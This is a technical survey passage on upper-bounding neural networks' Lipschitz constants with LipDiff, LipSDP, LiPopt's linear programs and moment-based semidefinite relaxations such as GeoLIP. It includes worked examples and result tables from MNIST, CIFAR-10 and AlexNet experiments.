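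The neuron counts for the first network and the two convolutional ones follow from the matrix sizes. The paper's text lists 128 hidden neurons for the first network, but its parameter count and matrix size match 256. The MNIST convolutional network has one convolutional and two fully connected layers. The CIFAR-10 network has three of each and classifies 80% of test images correctly.

On the three networks where LipSDP-Neuron finished, LipDiff with exact eigenvalues came within about 1% of its bound. With Lanczos steps, the gap was 1% to 4.5%. The two convolutional networks have no optimum to compare with. On CIFAR-10, Lanczos gave the tighter normalized bound, 0.42, because it finished all 2,000 steps, while the exact version reached the ten-hour limit.

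For the first three networks, Wang and colleagues also estimated L from below by computing gradients at 500,000 random inputs. The largest gradient norms were 1.57, 1.51 and 2.03, roughly a third of the upper bounds. The sample covers very little of the 784-dimensional input space, so it is largely unclear how much of the gap comes from looseness in the upper bounds.

A classifier's decision depends on the differences between class scores, so a Lipschitz bound for one score does not by itself certify the decision. With ten classes, one could run LipDiff on the difference between the winning score and each of the nine others.

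Memory use was 114 MB for the smallest network and 51 GB for the CIFAR-10 network with exact eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues describe the growth as roughly linear in the size of the constraint. This is true if size means the number of matrix entries, but memory grew with the square of the number of rows. The Lanczos versions used as much memory or more, up to 60 GB, because they also kept the full matrix to compute an exact eigenvalue. A version that stored only nonzero entries should need much less.

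Other first-order solvers did worse. SCS matched Mosek on the two networks with one hidden layer but took 23 to 50 times as long. On the network with two hidden layers, it returned 7.38, slightly below Mosek's 7.43, and Wang and colleagues could not tell whether that was a valid bound. When limited to 50 iterations, SCS sometimes returned zero or infinity. COSMO, another first-order solver, failed to converge on a problem with 800 rows.

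### AlexNet

The largest test used AlexNet, an early convolutional network that sorts photographs from the ImageNet data set into 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues applied LipDiff to two parts of the network, used plain matrix norms for the first two convolutional layers, and multiplied the results, so they did not solve one program for the whole network.

| Part of AlexNet | Rows of C | Product bound | LipDiff | Normalized bound |
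| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last three convolutional layers | 140,609 | 2,886.73 | 2,354.77 | 0.82 |
| Three fully connected layers | 17,409 | 67.77 | 22.41 | 0.33 |

The matrix sizes fit the standard version of AlexNet, which has 108,160 hidden neurons in the first of these parts and 8,192 in the second. Together the two parts give a normalized bound of 0.27, a reduction of 73%. Most of the improvement comes from the smaller program, which covers the fully connected layers. The absolute bound is still very large, since the two parts alone contribute a factor of about 52,800.

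According to Wang and colleagues, earlier attempts to scale LipSDP, including the chordal methods, had not reached CIFAR-10 or ImageNet networks. Their AlexNet result extends the approach to ImageNet, but it is less certain than their other results because the matrix for the convolutional part was too large for them to compute its eigenvalue exactly. Storing the full matrix would take about 158 GB, twice the memory of one of their graphics processors, so they estimated the eigenvalue with 9,200 Lanczos steps.

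### When is a value a guaranteed bound?

Wang and colleagues state that any value LipDiff returns is a valid upper bound. The argument above proves this for every step of the optimization, provided that η is exact or an overestimate. A Lanczos estimate, however, approaches η from below, because the algorithm restricts C to a subspace and finds the largest eigenvalue there. Restricting a matrix in this way can never raise its largest eigenvalue, a fact that *Nonsmooth Rate-of-Convergence Analyses of Algorithms for Eigenvalue Optimization* (2018) uses in its proofs. The computed J may therefore be too small, and the weight ρ multiplies the error in η.

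Taking too few Lanczos steps can give an invalid bound. Consider an extreme case in the example network, where all the unknowns are zero. The only nonzero entries of C are then the output weights 1 and 2, and η = √5. The correct cost is 7√5, which gives a loose but valid bound of 7.83. One Lanczos step from the first coordinate vector estimates η as 0, which would make the bound 0. A second step happens to find √5 exactly.

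The AlexNet figure, on which the 73% reduction depends, is an estimate. It may well be correct, because Lanczos estimates of extreme eigenvalues usually converge quickly in practice. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used Lanczos only to choose the steps and computed the reported values from exact eigenvalues.

The published pseudocode omits this final check. It computes the cost from the Lanczos matrix and returns the value from the last step. Returning the last value is a second problem, because subgradient steps can raise the cost. Starting at the product bound guarantees a result at least as good as that bound only if the algorithm keeps the lowest value it has verified.

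The layer recursion can also verify a result, using the final multipliers converted to λ_i = 2τ_i/γ. If every M_i passes its test, the result is valid, however inaccurate the Lanczos estimates were. This replaces one eigenvalue problem for the whole network with calculations on single layers. In the large AlexNet part, the wider hidden layer has 64,896 neurons, so one full matrix would take about 34 GB. That is demanding, but it fits within the 528 GB of memory on the server that Wang and colleagues used.

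### Conflicting results on deep networks

Xu and Sivaranjani included LipDiff in their 2024 benchmark of random networks and got much worse results. With 80 neurons per layer, its normalized bound was 1.7 at 20 layers, 156 at 30 and 19 at 75. At 100 layers, LipDiff exceeded the 15-minute time limit. The results for networks with 50 layers varied even more. The table lists these networks in order of their product bound.

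| Neurons per layer | Product bound | LipDiff, normalized bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.013 | 23 |
| 80 | 0.057 | 5.3 and 5.5 |
| 100 | 46.5 | 10,623 |
| 20 | 49.7 | 118,628 |
| 40 | 260.8 | 2,635,013 |

The network with 80 neurons per layer appears in two of the paper's tables with slightly different LipDiff bounds and times, probably from separate runs. The difference in bounds suggests that the result depends on some random choice, such as the starting point or the first Lanczos vector.

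Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) found a similar pattern on new random networks. LipDiff gave the loosest bounds of the methods they compared on small networks, and on networks with 30 to 70 layers its bounds were consistently above the product bound. They call these values invalid, but they are still valid upper bounds, though useless because the product bound is tighter.

LipDiff should never do worse than the product bound if it starts from the formula and returns the lowest value it finds. The runs that did worse either started elsewhere, returned a later and worse value, or failed numerically. Xu and Sivaranjani's 2024 paper does not give the starting point or the number of steps, and Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply.

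A different starting point may plausibly explain the ratios that Xu and Sivaranjani found. The example command on the code page of Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) uses a separate option to start from the formula, and a user could leave that option out. The page also covers only three combinations of data set and network, so testing random networks requires adapting the code somewhat. In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, LipDiff with a random start ended at 2,202 on the MNIST convolutional network and 1,732 on the CIFAR-10 network. These values are 89 and 49 times the product bound, similar to several of Xu and Sivaranjani's ratios.

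The penalty weight may explain why the failures are so much worse on some networks. It contains products of squared layer norms, so if every layer had norm 2, each additional layer would roughly quadruple it. In the benchmark network with 50 layers of 40 neurons, the product bound of 260.8 and the output layer's maximum norm of 1.8 imply a weight of roughly 200,000 or more. Adam moves every unknown by a similar distance per step, regardless of its gradient's size. The limits on the neurons appear in C as coefficients of the μ_i, so raising every μ_i by 0.05 can raise an entry of C by about 10,000. The objective then multiplies this increase by the penalty weight of 200,000, which gives a bound of about 10⁹.

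The LipDiff bound on that network was about 7 × 10⁸, close to the rough estimate. For the networks with 20 and 100 neurons per layer, the same estimate is off by a factor of about 15, too low for the first and too high for the second. The table also fits the conjecture, since the three networks with large product bounds have by far the worst results. But a large weight cannot explain the failure on the 30-layer network, where the product bound is only 0.010 and LipDiff returned 156 times as much. On that network, a single step of the size that Wang and colleagues used would exceed the product bound.

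All of this is consistent with the proof that EP-LipSDP and LipSDP have the same optimum. EP-LipSDP also did better than ECLipsE in the feedback tests of Wang, Seiler and colleagues, which included networks with up to 100 layers. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the starting point, the step sizes or the solver rather than the reformulation.

Rescaling the network would test the conjecture directly. Dividing each weight matrix by its norm makes the product bound 1 and leaves the normalized LipSDP bound unchanged, because the slope inequalities do not depend on scale. For the network with 50 layers of 40 neurons, the penalty weight would fall from at least 200,000 to about 500. If LipDiff then worked well from the same kind of start, the large penalty weight would be the likely cause of its poor results without rescaling. Logging the initial objective value would also show whether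 a run had started from the product bound.

Kuang and colleagues need no penalty because they use gradients to minimize the product bound itself over rescalings of a ReLU network. Every step therefore gives a valid bound if the program computes the norms accurately. The same search works for other activations whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value. For networks trained with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, they report that the gap between their bound and ECLipsE's almost disappears.

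## How do linear programs bound the Jacobian norm as a polynomial?

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, can take. Replacing each activation's derivative with a free variable between 0 and 1 turns this norm into the maximum of a polynomial, which linear programs can bound from above. On a heavily pruned digit classifier, the bound was at most 5% above the true constant. For densely connected networks, the programs grow so fast that usually only the smallest one, which gives the loosest bound, is practical.

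The published experiments measure input changes in the maximum norm, which is the largest change in any one coordinate. This norm suits attacks that may alter every pixel of an image slightly. LipSDP bounds the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm, and converting to the maximum norm multiplies the bound by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 28 for MNIST images.

### The Jacobian as a polynomial

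For a network with one output, the chain rule gives the Jacobian at an input x as

J(x) = W_l D_{l−1} W_{l−1} ⋯ D_1 W_1.

The diagonal matrix D_i holds the derivatives of the activations in layer i. For a ReLU, each derivative is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. In the maximum norm, the size of J(x) is the largest value of J(x)t over all directions t whose coordinates lie between −1 and 1.

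A variable σ_j replaces the derivative of each neuron j and can take any value in [0,1], regardless of the input. Jt is then a polynomial in the σ's and t's. Its maximum is an upper bound on L because the σ's can reproduce the Jacobian at every input.

For the example network f(x) = φ(2x_1) + 2φ(x_2), the polynomial is

2σ_1 t_1 + 2σ_2 t_2.

Its maximum is 4, reached when all four variables equal 1. This is also the true constant in the maximum norm, since the gradient is (2, 2) where both neurons are active. The product bound is 6 because the operator norm is now the largest sum of absolute values in a row, which is 2 for the first weight matrix and 3 for the second.

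In general, each term of the polynomial corresponds to one path from an input to the output. Its variables are the t of that input and the σ of every hidden neuron on the path, and its coefficient is the product of the weights along the path. The polynomial's degree is therefore l, the number of weight matrices, which is 2 with one hidden layer and 3 with two.

The polynomial is linear in each variable, so it reaches its maximum at a corner, where every σ is 0 or 1 and every t is −1 or 1. One could check every activation pattern, meaning every choice of active and inactive neurons, but each additional neuron doubles the number of patterns. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) proves that finding the maximum is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

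### When the maximum is the true constant

The maximum equals L if and only if some input produces a maximizing pattern or comes arbitrarily close to doing so. Otherwise it is only an upper bound on L.

With one hidden layer, every pattern occurs if the rows of W_1 are linearly independent, because W_1 x + b_1 can then take any value. This is typical when the layer is no wider than the input. Wang, Prakriya and Jha checked every pattern for MNIST classifiers with 8 and 16 hidden neurons and also computed gradients at 200,000 sampled inputs. On both networks, the largest sampled gradient norm matched the maximum over all patterns to two decimals, so that maximum was the true Lipschitz constant to that precision.

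The earlier example g(x) = φ(x + b_1) − φ(x + b_2) shows how the two can differ. Its polynomial is (σ_1 − σ_2)t, with maximum 1, the same as LipSDP's bound. This maximum requires one active and one inactive neuron, but if b_1 = b_2, the neurons always switch together.

Depth rules out further activation patterns. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a second-layer neuron with only negative weights and no bias can never be active, but its σ can still equal 1 in the polynomial.

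An exact method has to make each σ depend on the sign of its neuron's input. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* does this with a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program covers a bounded set of network inputs. Solving it takes exponential time in the worst case, but stopping early still gives a valid upper bound.

The ReLU is not differentiable at zero, and the chain rule can return a wrong derivative there. The same paper proves that almost all choices of weights and biases avoid this error. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) proves that the largest Jacobian norm obtained from the chain rule is a valid Lipschitz bound for every ReLU network.

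### Proving a bound with products

*Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) introduced LiPopt, which bounds the polynomial without searching for its maximum. A number λ is an upper bound on a polynomial p exactly when λ − p is never negative for the allowed values of the variables. LiPopt proves that λ − p is never negative by writing it as a sum of terms that clearly cannot be negative.

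The building blocks are the factors σ_j, 1 − σ_j, 1 + t_k and 1 − t_k. None of them is ever negative, so neither are their products or any sum of those products with nonnegative weights. For the example network,

4 − (2σ_1 t_1 + 2σ_2 t_2) = 2(1 − σ_1) + 2σ_1(1 − t_1) + 2(1 − σ_2) + 2σ_2(1 − t_2).

Every term on the right is nonnegative, so the polynomial never exceeds 4. Such an identity is called a Krivine–Handelman certificate. The underlying theorem guarantees that one exists whenever λ − p is strictly positive for all allowed values, but the products may need many factors.

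LiPopt therefore limits the products to at most k factors and searches for the smallest λ that has a certificate. Two polynomials are equal when the coefficients of every monomial match. Here each coefficient depends linearly on λ and the weights, so the search is a linear program, which minimizes a linear objective under linear equations and inequalities.

Raising the degree k adds products, so the bound can only fall or stay the same, and it converges to the maximum of the polynomial p. The programs thus form a hierarchy of order k. If k is less than l, no sum of products can contain the highest-degree terms of p, so the linear program has no feasible point.

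### What a higher degree adds

Consider a network with two inputs and four hidden ReLU neurons:

h(x) = φ(x_1 + x_2) + φ(x_1 − x_2) + φ(−x_1 + x_2) + φ(−x_1 − x_2).

This equals twice the larger of |x_1| and |x_2|, so L = 2 in the maximum norm. The product bound is 8. The linear program gives 4 at degree 2 and the exact value, 2, at degree 3.

The degree-2 bound is loose because a product of two factors can relate only two variables. The relaxation allows each neuron to be active half the time, exactly when every t_k has the same sign as that neuron's weight on input k. This would require t_1 = t_2 at all times for the first neuron, whose weights are (1, 1), and t_1 = −t_2 at all times for the second, whose weights are (1, −1). These requirements contradict each other, but the contradiction appears only when a neuron and both inputs are considered together, which takes products of three factors.

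The same reasoning applies to any network with one hidden layer. The degree-2 bound is at least half the sum of the absolute path weights, where a path weight is the product of the weights along one path. In a dense network, many paths have opposite signs and cancel in the true maximum but not in this sum, so the degree-2 bound should become looser as the layer gets wider.

### How fast the programs grow

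With n variables, the number of products with at most k factors grows like n^k. An MNIST network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons has 884 variables, one for each of the 784 pixels and 100 neurons. Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million products at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. The linear program has one unknown weight for each product and one equation for each monomial, so it has about 390,000 equations at degree 2 and 116 million at degree 3.

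Each additional layer makes this worse by raising the lowest usable degree by one. Commercial solvers can handle much larger linear programs than semidefinite ones, but not programs that grow this quickly.

### Why sparse connections help

LiPopt can leave out most of the products if each neuron has few connections. It relies on a sparse version of the certificate, which requires dividing the variables into overlapping groups that meet two conditions:

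- each term of the polynomial uses variables from a single group;
- the groups have an order in which the overlap between each group and all earlier ones lies inside one earlier group.

The maximal cliques of a chordal graph, which also split the LipSDP matrix, satisfy the second condition. When both conditions hold, the bounds still converge to the maximum even if each product only uses factors from one group. The number of products then grows with the number of groups times the k-th power of the largest group's size, so the size of the largest group matters much more than the number of groups.

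LiPopt forms one group for each neuron in the last hidden layer. The group contains that neuron and every input and earlier neuron with a path to it. If connections are sparse and the network is shallow, few paths lead to any one neuron, so the groups stay small. In convolutional layers, neighbouring neurons share most of their inputs, so with a fixed number of channels the group size grows only with the cube of the depth.

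In a dense network, every input and earlier neuron has a path to every neuron in the last hidden layer, so each group in the MNIST example contains 785 of the 884 variables. LiPopt can drop only products that involve two different hidden neurons, which make up about 1% of the total at degree 2 and 4% at degree 3.

Pruned networks can violate the second condition because their remaining connections are irregular. The bounds may then fail to converge to the maximum, but each one is still valid, since any certificate the program finds is a proof of the bound.

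### Results on sparse networks

Latorre and colleagues first tested random networks with one or two hidden layers, averaging results over ten networks for each width and sparsity level. They solved the linear programs with Gurobi on a quad-core machine with 16 GB of memory. For comparison, they used Mosek to solve a semidefinite relaxation of the same polynomial problem and estimated a lower bound on L from gradients at 50,000 random points.

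At the lowest possible degree, LiPopt's bounds were competitive with the semidefinite relaxation's, especially for networks with two hidden layers. At one degree higher, they were tighter in every configuration. The product bounds were too large to fit on the plots. LiPopt's running time depended heavily on sparsity, while the semidefinite relaxation's depended only on network size. LiPopt was therefore faster on the larger networks at a fixed sparsity level, and its bounds there were also tighter.

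They also trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, then pruned 95% of its weights without losing test accuracy. The table gives bounds for the score of one digit.

| Method | Value | Normalized bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product bound | 691.5 | 1 |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 98.8 | 0.143 |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 | 0.137 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 | 0.128 |
| Sampled lower bound | 84.2 | – |

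The true constant lies between 84.2 and 88.3, so the degree-4 bound is nearly tight. Most of the improvement over the product bound comes from the polynomial formulation, since even the semidefinite relaxation is seven times tighter than the product bound. Latorre and colleagues do not give running times for this network.

### Results as networks become denser

Chen and colleagues ran the LiPopt code on random networks with increasingly dense connections. The nonzero weights lie in a band around the diagonal of each weight matrix, and a higher setting widens the band. Magron and Wang (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, note that this pattern strongly affects the number of variables in LiPopt's linear programs. The tests ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and the reported times include only the solver's running time.

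| Hidden layers | Band setting | Degree 3 | Degree 4 | Sampled lower bound | Degree 3, seconds | Degree 4, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 20 | 1.55 | 1.43 | 1.05 | 2.4 | 128 |
| 80 | 40 | 2.86 | out of memory | 1.56 | 10.4 | – |
| 80 | 60 | 3.85 | out of memory | 1.65 | 21.0 | – |
| 80 | 80 | 4.68 | out of memory | 1.86 | 71.5 | – |
| 40 and 10 | 20 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 3.8 | 322 |
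| 40 and 10 | 40 | 1.68 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 28,034 |
| 40 and 10 | 60 | 3.01 | out of memory | 0.61 | 7.9 | – |
| 40 and 10 | 80 | 3.57 | out of memory | 0.62 | 6.3 | – |

On the network with one hidden layer, the degree-3 bound rose from 1.5 times the sampled value at the sparsest setting to 2.5 times at the densest. At the densest setting, a semidefinite relaxation of a more detailed polynomial problem gave a bound of 2.68 in about 10 seconds, while LiPopt gave 4.68 in 71.5 seconds.

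With two hidden layers, the lowest possible degree is 3. Raising the degree to 4 roughly halved the bound, but at a setting of 40 it increased the solving time from 5 seconds to almost eight hours. The hierarchy lets a user trade solving time for a tighter bound, but only in very large steps.

LiPopt also ran out of memory at degree 3 on a dense MNIST classifier with one hidden layer of 500 neurons. With LiPopt's usual groups, the linear program has about 1.9 billion products. Storing one number for each would take 15 GB, almost twice the laptop's memory.

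### Results on dense MNIST classifiers

Wang, Prakriya and Jha tested LiPopt at degree 2 on dense MNIST classifiers with one hidden layer, using a 48-processor workstation. They compared it with GeoLIP, their own semidefinite program for the maximum norm.

| Hidden neurons | Product bound | LiPopt, degree 2 | GeoLIP | Sampled lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 411.90 | 180.38 | 142.19 | 134.76 |
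| 16 | 578.54 | 259.44 | 185.18 | 175.24 |
| 64 | 1,207.70 | 510.00 | 287.60 | 253.89 |
| 128 | 2,004.34 | 780.46 | 346.27 | 266.22 |
| 256 | 2,697.38 | 1,011.65 | 425.04 | 306.98 |

For the two smallest networks, the sampled value equals the true Lipschitz constant, and LiPopt's bounds are 34% and 48% too large, respectively. At 256 neurons, LiPopt's bound is 3.3 times the sampled value. GeoLIP's is only 1.4 times that value, so most of LiPopt's gap comes from the degree-2 relaxation. This fits the argument that degree 2 misses much of the cancellation between paths. LiPopt's normalized bound still improved slightly with width, from 0.44 to 0.38, because the product bound loosened faster.

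LiPopt took 1,572 seconds per class with 16 hidden neurons and 2,690 seconds with 256. The time grew so little because the 784 inputs account for most of the program, so the number of products rises only from 1.3 million to 2.0 million. At degree 3, LiPopt's own estimate of its running time was at least 200 hours, even for the network with 8 hidden neurons. Networks with more than one hidden layer need at least degree 3, so LiPopt could not handle the deeper classifiers in the same study.

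Part of this difficulty comes from how LiPopt groups the variables. Most of its products involve several inputs, although no term of the polynomial contains more than one. For a network with one hidden layer, one could instead form a group for each input, containing that input and all the hidden neurons. These groups also satisfy both conditions. At degree 2 they give the same bound, because products of two inputs cannot tighten it, and with 16 hidden neurons the program is about 23 times smaller.

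At degree 3, this grouping would reduce the number of products for the 8-neuron network from about 665 million to 284,000, which a linear programming solver can easily handle. But the bound could be looser than LiPopt's at the same degree, because the grouping removes the products of one neuron and two inputs that made the bound for h exact.

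## When do semidefinite relaxations of the polynomial do better?

Semidefinite relaxations of the Jacobian polynomial give tighter bounds than LiPopt's lowest-degree linear programs when a network is densely connected. With one hidden layer, they also run faster on such networks, and a theorem limits how loose their bounds can be. Deeper networks have no such guarantee, and the published tests stop at about 500 hidden neurons. Bounds are again for the maximum norm unless stated otherwise.

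### The moment hierarchy

LiPopt builds its proofs from products of factors that are never negative. Squares of polynomials are never negative either, and semidefinite programs can search for proofs that use them. These programs form the moment hierarchy, often called Lasserre's hierarchy.

The network h from the previous section shows how it works. Its four hidden neurons have input weights (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and its true constant is 2, half of LiPopt's bound at degree 2. Since every σ_j is 0 or 1 at the maximum, one can write σ_j = (1 + s_j)/2, where s_j is 1 or −1. The polynomial then becomes the average of two expressions of the form

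p = s_1 t_1 + s_1 t_2 + s_2 t_1 − s_2 t_2,

where the second has −s_4 and −s_3 in place of s_1 and s_2. It is therefore enough to bound p. Its maximum is 2, because either the first two terms or the last two always cancel.

The relaxation replaces each product of two variables with a new unknown, such as a for s_1 t_1. The objective becomes a + b + c − d, which is linear. The unknowns fill a moment matrix, in which each entry stands for the product of its row label and its column label:

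```
         s_1   s_2   t_1   t_2
s_1   [  1     e     a     b  ]
s_2   [  e     1     c     d  ]
t_1   [  a     c     1     q  ]
t_2   [  b     d     q     1  ]
```

The full matrix also has a row and column for the constant 1, which make no difference here. Any choice of signs, written as a vector v, gives the matrix v v^T, which has no negative eigenvalues. The first order of the hierarchy, called Shor's relaxation, keeps this eigenvalue condition but doesn't require the entries to come from a choice of signs. Its optimum is 2√2, about 2.83, with a = b = c = 1/√2, d = −1/√2 and e = q = 0.

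Geometrically, Shor's relaxation replaces every sign with a unit vector, because a matrix with ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues contains the inner products of some unit vectors. In the optimum for h, the vectors for t_1 and t_2 are perpendicular, so their inner product is 0, whereas the product of two signs is always 1 or -1.

The second order adds a row for every product of two variables. One block of the larger matrix has the labels 1, s_1 t_1, s_1 t_2 and t_1 t_2:

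```
[ 1   a   b   q ]
[ a   1   q   b ]
[ b   q   1   a ]
[ q   b   a   1 ]
```

Multiplying this block on both sides by the vector (1, −1, −1, 1) shows that a + b ≤ 1 + q. The corresponding block for s_2 gives c − d ≤ 1 − q. Adding the two gives a + b + c − d ≤ 2, so the second-order bound is exact. The same proof in terms of squares is

2 − p = ¼(1 − s_1 t_1 − s_1 t_2 + t_1 t_2)² + ¼(1 − s_2 t_1 + s_2 t_2 − t_1 t_2)²,

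which holds whenever all four variables are 1 or −1.

The bounds converge to the true maximum as the order rises if the variables stay in a bounded set, and for most problems they reach it at a finite order. But with n variables, the matrix at order r has (n + r)!/(n! r!) rows, and Magron and Wang attribute the hierarchy's severe scaling problems to this growth. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons, the polynomial has 1,284 variables, so the matrix has 1,285 rows at order 1 and 826,255 at order 2.

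### Tying each derivative to its neuron

LiPopt lets each σ_j take any value in [0,1], whatever the input. Chen and colleagues instead describe the ReLU and its derivative exactly with polynomial conditions. If z is a neuron's input, y its output and u its derivative, the conditions are

y(y − z) = 0, y ≥ z, y ≥ 0,
u(u − 1) = 0, (u − ½)z ≥ 0.

The first line forces y to be the larger of z and 0. The second makes u equal to 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z.

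These conditions can rule out activation patterns that no input produces. For example, the network φ(−φ(x) − 1) is always zero because its second neuron never receives a positive input. The polynomial's maximum is 1 with free derivatives but 0 under the exact conditions. The maximum can still exceed the Lipschitz constant, because u can be either 0 or 1 when z = 0. For instance, the network g(x) = φ(x + b_1) − φ(x + b_2) with b_1 = b_2 is always zero, but at the kink one derivative can be 1 and the other 0, so the maximum is 1.

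The new conditions add the network's inputs x to the problem. For numerical reasons, Chen and colleagues limited every input coordinate to between −10 and 10. The bounds they call global therefore cover only this box, which contains every MNIST image.

### Second-order constraints on small groups

With one hidden layer, most constraints involve very few variables. The limits on the inputs and on the direction t each involve one coordinate, and the conditions on a derivative u_j involve only u_j and z_j. The exception is the equation z = W_1 x + b_1, which connects each neuron to every input. A sparse version of the hierarchy would need groups that contain all 784 inputs and one neuron. At the second order, each group's matrix would have 309,291 rows.

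Chen and colleagues call such a problem nearly sparse and treat the two kinds of constraint differently. Their heuristic relaxation has three parts:

- one first-order moment matrix for all the variables, which has 2,569 rows for the MNIST network;
- a second-order matrix with six rows for each pair (x_i, t_i) and each pair (u_j, z_j), or 1,284 small matrices in all;
- the equation z = W_1 x + b_1 in a weaker form, which requires only that the error and its square are zero on average.

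Every real input satisfies all these conditions, so the optimum is an upper bound on the polynomial over the box. This bound is never worse than the one from Shor's relaxation of the same problem, which lacks the small second-order matrices.

A second hidden layer adds terms with three variables, t_i u_j u_k, which a first-order matrix does not contain. Treating every product u_j u_k as a new variable would add 10,000 variables for two layers of 100 neurons. For each term, Chen and colleagues instead add a 3 × 3 matrix whose rows and columns are labelled 1, t_i and u_j u_k. Their test network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons needs 16,000 of these matrices. An MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons would need 23.5 million.

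### Results against LiPopt

The table shows the heuristic's results alongside LiPopt's on the random networks from the previous section, where a higher band setting means denser connections. Chen and colleagues used the second-order heuristic for networks with one hidden layer and a first-order version for those with two.

| Hidden layers | Band setting | Heuristic relaxation | LiPopt, degree 3 | Heuristic, seconds | LiPopt, seconds |
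| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 20 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 80 | 40 | 2.05 | 2.86 | 7.8 | 10.4 |
| 80 | 60 | 2.41 | 3.85 | 8.6 | 21.0 |
| 80 | 80 | 2.68 | 4.68 | 9.8 | 71.5 |
| 40 and 10 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 271 | 3.8 |
| 40 and 10 | 40 | 1.16 | 1.68 | 166 | 4.8 |
| 40 and 10 | 60 | 1.82 | 3.01 | 175 | 7.9 |
| 40 and 10 | 80 | 2.05 | 3.57 | 174 | 6.3 |

At the densest setting with one hidden layer, the heuristic bound is 1.4 times the largest sampled gradient norm. With two hidden layers, the heuristic is still tighter than LiPopt at degree 3 but takes far longer. LiPopt at degree 4 is tighter than the heuristic wherever it finished. On very small or very sparse networks, LiPopt at degree 3 is also sometimes tighter than the heuristic.

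In tests averaged over ten random networks with one hidden layer, Shor's relaxation and the heuristic gave nearly the same bounds. The heuristic's small second-order matrices lowered the bound more on the trained MNIST classifier with 500 hidden neurons, which had been too large for LiPopt. Shor's relaxation gave a bound of 17.85 in 48 minutes, and the heuristic gave 14.56 in 3.4 hours. The largest sampled gradient norm was 9.69, so the heuristic's bound is at most about 50% too large on the box.

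Chen and colleagues also used the method to certify this classifier's decisions. For each of the 45 pairs of classes, they bounded the difference between the two scores on a smaller box that still contains every image, and got bounds from 7.36 to 10.23. They certified 67.6% of the 10,000 test images against changes of up to 0.1 in every pixel, slightly more than the 65% that an earlier method certified.

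### Between the first and second order

*A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) makes the choice of small groups adjustable through two settings, which give relaxations between one order and the next. The level is the number of variables in each group that receives higher-order constraints, and the depth is the number of groups per constraint. Level 0 is Shor's relaxation, and a level that covers all the variables gives the full second-order relaxation. The 2020 heuristic is the special case with groups of two variables for the sparse constraints and no groups for the dense ones.

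They tested levels up to 8 on random networks with one hidden layer and as many inputs as neurons, again on a box from −10 to 10.

| Hidden neurons | Lower bound | Shor's relaxation | Level 8 | Shor, seconds | Level 8, seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 7 |
| 20 | 2.68 | 2.88 | 2.75 | 1.2 | 61 |
| 30 | 5.60 | 6.16 | 6.06 | 8.5 | 220 |
| 40 | 7.40 | 9.07 | 8.78 | 33 | 334 |

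At level 8, the bound was exact to the printed digits for 5 neurons. For 40 neurons, it closed only 17% of the gap between Shor's relaxation and the lower bound and took ten times as long. Larger networks have many more possible groups, and no known rule picks the best ones. In the paper's tests of selection rules on a graph problem, choosing groups at random did best most often. Chen and colleagues conclude that adapting the method to large real networks remains a big challenge.

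No polynomial method from 2025 or 2026 appears to have scaled to larger networks for this problem. Recent papers apply moment relaxations to related tasks. *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses them during training to choose activation functions. *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization* (2026) bounds the outputs, but not the Lipschitz constant, of a small network with three neurons per stage and up to 20 stages.

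### How loose can the bound be with one hidden layer?

Wang, Prakriya and Jha proved a limit on how loose Shor's relaxation can be for networks with one hidden layer. Their program, GeoLIP, applies this relaxation to the polynomial with free derivatives, which LiPopt also bounds. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang proposed an equivalent program in 2018, but without a guarantee.

The guarantee concerns the largest Jacobian norm over all activation patterns, possible or not, which Wang, Prakriya and Jha call the formal Lipschitz constant. For a network with one output, let column j of a matrix A hold neuron j's input weights multiplied by its output weight, and let y_j be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. The gradient is then Ay, and the formal constant is the largest value of

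- ‖Ay‖_1, the sum of the absolute entries, for the maximum norm;
- ‖Ay‖_2, the Euclidean length, for the Euclidean norm.

If each y_j were 1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1, this largest value would be a mixed norm of A, a well-studied quantity in functional analysis. Substituting y_j = (1 + s_j)/2, as in the example h, replaces each y_j with a sign s_j but leaves a term with no sign variable. Multiplying that term by one additional sign variable puts the problem in mixed-norm form without changing the maximum.

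GeoLIP replaces the signs with unit vectors. Grothendieck's inequality states that, for any matrix, this replacement raises the maximum by at most a fixed factor K_G. The two guarantees are therefore:

| Norm of the input change | Largest possible ratio of the relaxation to the formal constant |
| --- | --- |
| Maximum norm | K_G, less than 1.783 |
| Euclidean norm | √(π/2), about 1.253 |

Both factors come from turning the unit vectors back into signs. We draw a random direction from a normal distribution and replace each vector with the sign of its inner product with that direction. If two vectors have inner product r, the expected product of their signs is (2/π) arcsin(r).

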